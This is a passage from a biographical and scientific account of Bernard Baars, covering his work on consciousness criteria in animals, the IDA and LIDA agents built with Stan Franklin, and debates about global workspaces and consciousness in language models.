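The society's presidents have included supporters of rival theories as well as of the global workspace. Among the later ones are Dehaene (2005), David Rosenthal (2008), who defends a higher-order theory, Giulio Tononi (2009), who proposed integrated information theory, and Chalmers (2014). Kia Nobre of Yale University is president in 2026, and the annual meeting now rotates between Europe, the Americas and Asia. The society's history does not list *Consciousness and Cognition* among its official journals. *Psyche* was the official journal from 2007 to 2010, and the open-access *Neuroscience of Consciousness* has been since 2015. One of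 the three editors who launched it was Anil Seth, who had worked with Baars in San Diego a decade earlier.

### San Diego and the criteria for consciousness

Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the structure of antibodies, founded The Neurosciences Institute in 1981 as a private centre for brain research. By the time Baars arrived, it was in San Diego, and its scientists were building robots as well as studying brains. *Anil Seth publications* lists, among other papers from those years, one on a mobile robot that told textures apart with its whiskers and another on magnetic signals from the brains of people lying in a game of financial risk. In the preface to the textbook *Fundamentals of Cognitive Neuroscience* (Baars and Gage, 2013), Baars thanks Edelman and the Institute for a first-rate education in the biology of brains, "human, virtual, and squid".

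Baars joined The Neurosciences Institute some time between July 2000, when he was still using a Wright Institute address, and 2005, when he gave The Neurosciences Institute's address in his chapter on global workspace theory. A commentary he wrote with two of its researchers in 2004 suggests he was there by then. He was a senior fellow in theoretical neurobiology and later an affiliated fellow, the title he held by March 2020.

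Before moving to the Institute, Baars had argued in *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions in humans and other mammals* (2000) that the brain activity that accompanies consciousness goes back at least to the early mammals. At the Institute he developed the argument with Seth and with David Edelman, the founder's son. *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (Seth, Baars and Edelman, 2005) is their main statement of it.

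Scientists normally establish that a person is conscious of something by asking, but animals cannot answer. Some researchers look for the nearest substitute, such as rudimentary language or signs that an animal can judge its own knowledge, but such tests will miss any creature that has experiences and no way to comment on them. Seth and colleagues therefore used humans as the benchmark. Since accurate reports show which human states are conscious, researchers can identify what else accompanies those states and then look for the same features in other species.

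They began with brain activity. When people are conscious, the cortex and the thalamus exchange signals that are fairly fast and low in amplitude, spread widely, and change with the task. Other mammals show the same pattern. The three then added more than a dozen further properties that researchers could test across species. Some are psychological. For example, consciousness helps with learning and voluntary decisions, its contents are fleeting, and it binds separate sensory features into one scene. Others are closer to philosophy, such as the way people attribute their experiences to a self.

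The conclusion is that consciousness is a major biological adaptation that humans share with other mammals. In *A Scientific Method for the Study of Animal Consciousness*, a tutorial at the ASSC's tenth meeting, in Oxford, Edelman and Seth (2006) add that the basic layout of the thalamus and cortex has stayed much the same for some 200 million years. If a dog and its owner have the same structures, and these behave in the same way when both are awake and alert, anyone who thinks that only the owner is conscious has to explain what makes the difference.

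Consciousness is harder to identify in birds, reptiles and octopuses because they lack the mammalian brain system. In *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species* (2005), Edelman, Baars and Seth proposed looking for brain structures that share an ancestry with the mammalian ones and for similar physiological signs of conscious states. The Oxford tutorial mentioned suggestive resemblances in the brains of birds and recommended behavioural substitutes for verbal report, such as the "commentary key" that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig gave to monkeys with damage to the visual cortex. The monkeys could locate a light in the blind part of their visual field when they had to choose a position, but when they could also signal "no light", they did so for those same lights. They behaved much like human patients who point correctly to things they say they cannot see.

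*Human Consciousness* (2018) objects that the properties in a sixteen-item version of the list are not independent of one another. It argues that the involvement of the thalamus and cortex overlaps with "widespread brain effects", and that "sensory binding" makes sense only within a particular hypothesis. If the criteria overlap, an animal that meets ten of them has passed fewer than ten independent tests. Global workspace theory also predicts widespread effects, so an item that looks neutral favors the theory of Baars, who helped draw up the list. The same critique calls "fleetingness" and "stability" contradictory, which is less convincing, because a room can look steady while the eyes move around it, even though the person may be thinking about something else a second later.

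Later evidence supports the emphasis on cortex, at least in mammals. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) reviews studies in which damage to one cortical area removes the experience of colour and damage to another removes that of motion. Rats without a cortex appear to be severely impaired in complex spatial tasks and easily get trapped on platforms, although such animals can still feed and turn toward things. These studies cannot show whether an animal that never had a cortex, such as an octopus, is conscious by some other means.

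Baars has been more cautious than his co-author David Edelman about consciousness in animals without a cortex. Edelman helped edit Low's *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012), which holds that an animal can apparently have feelings without a neocortex and includes birds and octopuses among the creatures with the necessary brain mechanisms. Baars told *Scientific American* that the evidence favours at least sensory consciousness in all animals with a cortex, but that the alternatives to cortex lack its enormous bandwidth.

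### Joining forces with Edelman

*Neural Darwinism and consciousness* (2005) appeared between the two papers on animals in the same issue of *Consciousness and Cognition*. In it, Seth and Baars checked Gerald Edelman's theory against sixteen properties of consciousness. Edelman held that brains develop and work by selection among populations of neurons, and that consciousness arises from reentry, the constant two-way signalling between populations in the thalamus and cortex. He called the set of neurons involved at any moment the dynamic core. The assessment was hardly independent, since Baars worked at Edelman's institute and had co-founded the journal.

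Six years later, in *Biology of Consciousness*, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) argued that the dynamic core and the global workspace, though proposed independently, are closely related. The blog Conscious Entities welcomed this "remarkable alliance" in a field it described as having more theories than authors. The two ideas fit together well, largely because Edelman proposed a mechanism in the brain and Baars proposed a function for consciousness. Since they answer different questions, their compatibility is not strong evidence for either one.

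### Textbooks, courses and the 2019 book

Baars also wanted undergraduates to learn about consciousness. He and Nicole Gage published *Cognition, Brain, and Consciousness* in 2007, with a second edition in 2010, because they thought existing cognitive neuroscience textbooks suited biologists better than psychology students. The book introduces the anatomy step by step and has readers draw the brain as they go. *Fundamentals of Cognitive Neuroscience* is a shorter version for beginners. It treats consciousness as a standard topic, which few psychology textbooks would have done when Baars was a student. Its eighth chapter, "The brain is conscious", comes between the chapters on hearing and memory, and the memory chapter includes a debate about whether people need consciousness to learn from episodes in their lives.

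Baars also taught a web course for the University of Arizona's Center for Consciousness Studies. *Consciousness* (Baars and McGovern, 2007), the syllabus for the first run, set out twelve weeks of lectures, online discussions and "phenomenology labs", in which students kept a diary of their own experience. In the second week they watched for slips and automatic actions while doing several things at once. In the eighth they collected errors of speech and action, the subject of Baars's dissertation thirty years earlier. The course ran again from September to December 2008.

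On the course website, Baars also posted a talk on neurofeedback, training in which people watch a signal from their own brain and try to change it. He predicted that the training works only if they are conscious of the signal. This follows from his claim that consciousness gives access to otherwise separate parts of the brain, and an experimenter could test it by keeping people unaware of the signal. Baars noted that many existing studies were only proofs of principle and that the field badly needed better research.

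From then on, Baars increasingly addressed the general public. With Natalie Geld, a writer and former news producer, he co-founded the Society for Mind Brain Sciences, which describes itself as a network of scientists, scholars, futurists and humanists and has promoted his online courses. It is an outreach organisation and, unlike the ASSC, has no elections or annual meetings of researchers. Geld also edited *On Consciousness: Science & Subjectivity* (Nautilus Press, 2019), which collects updated versions of his work on the workspace, and Baars started a podcast of the same name with David Edelman. The International Neural Network Society gave him its Hermann von Helmholtz Award in 2019 for his contributions to research on perception, according to *Prof. Bernard J. Baars*, a San Diego Reader notice for a March 2020 reading from the book.

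His most recent dated research paper appears to be the one on the prefrontal cortex that he published with Geld and Robert Kozma in November 2021. *Bernard Baars*, a March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia entry, describes him in the present tense as an affiliated fellow of the Institute.

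## Work with Stan Franklin and views on machine consciousness

Baars had taken the idea of a workspace from a computer program, and in the 1990s Stan Franklin (1931–2023) began to implement the theory as software. Franklin was a mathematician from Memphis, Tennessee, who had introduced sequential spaces in topology before he moved to computer science. At the University of Memphis he founded a group that built what he called "conscious" software agents, putting the word in quotation marks himself. An agent here is a program that repeatedly senses its surroundings and chooses an action.

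Baars supplied the theory and its psychological evidence, and Franklin's group wrote the software. The theory left some questions open, such as which processes compete for the workspace and what each receiver does with a broadcast, and the programmers drew on other theories of memory and perception to settle them. Such a program is a useful check on a theory that critics call vague, because it can show that the theory is coherent enough to build, though not that brains work the same way.

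### IDA and LIDA

IDA stands for Intelligent Distribution Agent. The US Navy, which funded the work, uses "distribution" for moving sailors to new posts when their current ones end. *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, a page from the society Baars founded with Geld, describes IDA as connected to the internet and various databases and able to negotiate with sailors in natural language. An assignment had to take account of Navy policies and the sailor's preferences, among other things. *Towards Parallel Selective Attention Using Psychophysiological States* lists these factors but calls the Navy program LIDA, which is the name of its successor.

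Accounts differ on how much IDA achieved. The society's page describes it as performing all the personnel tasks of a human. Franklin was more cautious, writing in *"Conscious" Software Agents* that the technology, "if successful", should automate the work of many human information agents.

The added L in LIDA stands for "Learning". Franklin's group also meant LIDA to be a general model of the mind, covering humans and animals as well as software.

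### One assignment, step by step

The basic unit of both models is the cognitive cycle, which *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) breaks into nine steps. Suppose a sailor whose posting ends in three months writes to ask for a shore job in San Diego.

The agent first interprets the message, picking out the sailor, the request and the place. It puts these in a temporary store, where they act as cues to retrieve related memories, perhaps the sailor's service record or an earlier exchange about sea duty. In the model, all of these steps are unconscious.

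The agent contains many codelets, small programs that each do one job. Attention codelets then search the store for anything new, relevant or urgent. One might detect that the posting is about to end, and another that the request conflicts with Navy policy. Each gathers the related information into a coalition, and the coalitions compete. If the coalition about the end of the posting wins, the global workspace broadcasts its information to the whole system.

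Stored procedures whose conditions match the broadcast now respond. One might search the list of vacancies, and another might ask the sailor for a second choice. Each makes a copy of itself with this sailor's details filled in. The agent selects and carries out one action, such as the search. It also creates an expectation codelet to monitor the result. If the search finds no jobs, this codelet tries to bring the failure into the workspace on a later cycle.

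In LIDA, the broadcast also triggers learning, and its conscious content determines what the agent learns. The agent stores the episode, strengthens or adds links between the things it recognises, and adjusts its procedures.

Completing an assignment takes many cycles because the agent has to compare jobs and negotiate. For deliberate choices, Franklin adapted an idea from William James, who held that the thought of an action leads to the action unless another thought blocks it. When a candidate job reaches the workspace, other codelets may object or make rival proposals, and the agent offers the job if no objection or rival proposal prevails.

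In 2011, Madl and colleagues estimated how long one cycle takes in a human brain. Under the best conditions, recognition takes 80 to 100 milliseconds. The conscious broadcast starts 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus, and selecting an action takes another 60 to 110, for a total of 260 to 390. *Embodied Intelligence*, a later account of LIDA, gives a range of 200 to 500. Earlier descriptions of IDA had assumed five to ten cycles a second, but at the 2011 estimate only two or three whole cycles would fit into a second end to end. The figures are compatible because cycles in the model can overlap, provided that the conscious broadcasts still come one at a time.

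The LIDA model also implies that consciousness comes in separate moments with short gaps between them. Psychologist John Stroud's earlier version of this idea held that each moment contains an entirely new set of perceptions, which Alan Allport's experiments on what people see as simultaneous seemed to contradict. LIDA lets important perceptions carry over from one moment to the next, and an agent built on it reproduced Allport's data. A second agent matched human times in a simple reaction task. These matches are encouraging, but programmers set how often each component runs, so the agents' human-like timing is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about people would be.

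### The joint papers

Baars and Franklin's papers apply the theory to existing problems in psychology and computer science. *How conscious experience and working memory interact* (2003) addresses working memory, which people use to keep a telephone number in mind while dialing it. The standard model, by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, has a store for sounds, a "sketchpad" for images and a central executive. Baars and Franklin pointed out that people are conscious of much of what these parts do. They hear the number in inner speech, or have a vaguer sense of intending to recall it, and can report both accurately. The standard model did not explain this. Baars and Franklin proposed that consciousness recruits unconscious specialized processes to do the detailed work, and used IDA's cycle to show how this could happen when a person rehearses an item and then says it aloud.

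Baars worked with Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, on the frame problem. This was originally the narrow logical problem of how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor broadened it to ask how people find what is relevant to a decision without checking everything they know, when almost any of it might matter. For example, if the sailor mentions a child who starts school in September, the agent has to discover that this affects the date of the move but not the choice of ship.

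In 2005, Shanahan and Baars answered that no central process has to search, because the workspace broadcasts the problem and all the specialist processes check at the same time whether they can contribute. The winning contributions then form a single sequence of steps. Shanahan and Baars tentatively concluded that consciousness and a solution to the frame problem go together in living things. LIDA works on the same principle, and Madl and colleagues write that consciousness solves the "relevancy problem" of finding the right resources.

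This removes the need to search one item at a time, but each specialist still has to detect when it is relevant, and something has to rank those that respond. In a personnel program, the programmers can specify in advance many of the conditions under which a specialist is relevant. Fodor was worried about minds that cope with situations nobody foresaw, and in those situations the proposal depends heavily on how well the specialists learn.

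The 2007 paper, *An architectural model of conscious and unconscious brain functions*, presented the theory and Franklin's model as a single architecture. Baars and Franklin argued that neural networks had become sophisticated but did little to explain how the parts of a mind work together. They wanted a design that worked in practice, could control an independent agent, gave consciousness a plausible role and could be implemented in neurons.

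Two years later, Baars and Franklin published "Consciousness is computational". Its abstract, which PhilArchive reproduces in part, describes two main functions of consciousness. The first is to recruit resources and guide learning through the global broadcast. The second is to present current conditions and problems to a "self" system, which they connected with the frontal lobes and the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain. They called any agent that implements the theory and the LIDA cycle "functionally conscious", including some software and robots. They distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences, which they thought machines might approach as engineers added more brain-like features.

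Franklin used the same distinction for his own agents. He called IDA "conscious" in the sense that it implemented Baars's theory, but left open whether it had experience, as in the title of a 2003 chapter, "IDA: A Conscious Artifact?" He was sympathetic to a positive answer. The University at Buffalo's *Franklin quotes* (2009), notes for a course on computational theories of consciousness, quotes Franklin and colleagues asking why, if all mammals are conscious, consciousness should not extend to artificial systems that "process information in much the same way". The notes include the objection that this assumes experience depends on function. Walter Freeman, for example, attributed experience to a physical feature, the dense tissue between nerve cell bodies.

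### Baars on conscious machines

Baars has sounded more doubtful than Franklin about machine consciousness. He discussed it on his podcast at least three times between 2020 and 2023. The account below relies on the producer's summaries of those conversations in the show notes.

In an April 2020 episode of On Consciousness & the Brain with Bernard Baars, Baars and his co-host David Edelman talked to Jeff Krichmar of the University of California, Irvine, who builds robots with controllers modelled on brains. Krichmar had used such robots to test Gerald Edelman's theory of neural selection. They discussed whether anyone could build what Gerald Edelman had called a "conscious artifact". According to the episode's notes, Baars explained why it would be ambitious to attribute consciousness to a machine, and the other two argued against him. Two of the obstacles they discussed were practical. Computers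 use far more energy than brains, and ever smaller circuits have trouble getting rid of heat. Baars remained sceptical, but according to the notes all three eventually agreed that a conscious artifact is at least possible.

A year later, in May 2021, Baars was firmer. The podcast's episode archive, On Consciousness with Bernard Baars (2023), records that he and the neuropsychologist Heather Berlin both doubted that humanity would be able to create conscious machines. They reasoned that the biological components of consciousness appear to be "fundamental building blocks", even though scientists do not yet fully understand consciousness.

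The third conversation appeared in January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guests were Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University, and Rachel St. Clair, founder of the AI company Simuli. Baars questioned the popular idea that machine consciousness is imminent, arguing that conscious brains evolved over an enormously long time in changing environments. The group also discussed whether a conscious artificial general intelligence would need a global workspace.

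The ethical worries in that episode applied whether or not machines were conscious. The notes mention armed drones in the war in Ukraine and social media companies' trouble telling bots from people, and include a comparison of the moment to the early days of nuclear weapons. The discussion also covered surveillance, mass deception and Daniel Dennett's view that humanlike AI systems should be treated as counterfeits.

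Some of this scepticism is clearly compatible with "Consciousness is computational". Someone can think a machine could be conscious in principle and still doubt that engineers are close to building one, and the 2020 and 2023 episodes go little further than that. The 2009 paper also claimed only functional consciousness for existing agents. It treated experience as dependent on further brain-like features, which fits Baars's interest in biology.

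The 2021 remark is harder to reconcile with the title. If consciousness requires living tissue, computation alone isn't enough. Baars can't easily avoid the contradiction by saying that the paper was about function and the podcast about experience, because that distinction underlies Chalmers's hard problem, which he dismisses as untestable.

His work on animals probably explains the doubt better. He inferred that other mammals are conscious from the cortex and thalamus they share with humans. A computer has neither structure, so the argument doesn't support machine consciousness. It doesn't count against it either, because it was never meant to identify what consciousness requires. Franklin's question about artificial systems replaces shared anatomy with similar processing, and the two men seem to disagree about whether that substitution is legitimate.

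### Language agents and workspaces in language models

Other researchers have since applied the theory to large language models. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, a paper that circulated from 2024, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, programs that combine a language model with separate parts for perception, memory and planning. They read the theory as requiring parallel modules that compete to get information through a bottleneck into a workspace, which processes it and broadcasts the result to enough of the modules. They argue that if the theory is correct, existing language agents are either already conscious or could easily be made so.

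The argument is valuable because it applies the theory as stated. Its weak point is assuming that meeting the conditions is sufficient for experience. Baars declined to claim this in 2005 and listed further requirements, including interaction with a self-system.

A workspace may also develop without anyone designing it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported evidence of one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They looked for internal patterns that a model could put into words. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would alter the chance of the model producing each word, immediately or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a pattern for every word in the vocabulary, and they named the set the J-space after the Jacobian, the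 mathematical tool they used.

They then changed the patterns to see whether the model used them. In one test, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. This is good evidence of something like a broadcast, since several processes were using the same piece of information.

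Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. This resembles Baars's contrast between a narrow conscious stream and a large amount of automatic processing.

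The model differs from the theory in important ways. Its J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time, while Baars put the human limit at one to four unrelated items. Some of the model's concepts are presumably related, however. Information passes through the network once for each word instead of circulating in loops, and Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialists at the input. They also could not tell whether entry to the J-space involves the sharp competition found in brains. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

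Anthropic invited outside comment. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced some of the findings in a model from outside Anthropic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) saw a similar functional architecture but pointed to key differences from the brain and urged caution.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) points out that in any system with a workspace, a module that receives a broadcast may combine it with its own information, as the theory requires, or pass on an answer that another module worked out. The researchers built a small language model in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football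 and is in the kitchen. They inserted the first module's message from the second story into the first story and asked where the football was. A receiver that ignored the message would answer "room", and one that passed on the other story's answer would answer "kitchen". Only a receiver that combined "Bill" with its own information would answer "hospital". Their main models gave the combined answer in 97 per cent of such cases.

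Other models with a workspace failed the test. One hardly used its broadcast, and of two that differed only in their training data, one combined information and the other only relayed it. Franklin's programmers wrote IDA's receivers, so they knew what the receivers did with a broadcast. When a network learns its own methods, the right architecture alone does not show that it works as Baars's theory describes.

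Anil Seth, Baars's former colleague in San Diego, rejects this approach. In *Nature* in 2026, he, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it gets. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, sets out their three arguments: intelligence and consciousness are different things, there are reasons to doubt that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and some theories make consciousness depend on what a system is made of. Seth, Block and Tononi conclude that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious, and they worry that a different assumption would divert concern from people and animals. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth goes further and argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism.

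Steve Fleming, who studies self-awareness, objects that the three define intelligence too broadly. They count performing any function as intelligence, so no ability that a scientist could measure in an AI system would count as evidence of consciousness. Yet researchers have made progress with humans by using Baars's contrastive method, which compares conscious and unconscious processing to find functions, such as global availability, that accompany the conscious kind. Fleming's objection is strong against the first line of argument, but it does not answer the other two, because a function that accompanies consciousness in people might still need biology to produce it.

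Seth also contributed, with Baars's frame-problem co-author Shanahan, to a more agnostic study, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). It sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which consciousness is supposed to arise, from outward behaviour and computation to the living body and its environment. It then calculates how likely a system is to be capable of consciousness, given the evidence and the weight an assessor puts on each level. For current language models, the illustrative results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this is not a measured range of probabilities, and that the choice of theory affects the result as much as the reading of the evidence does.
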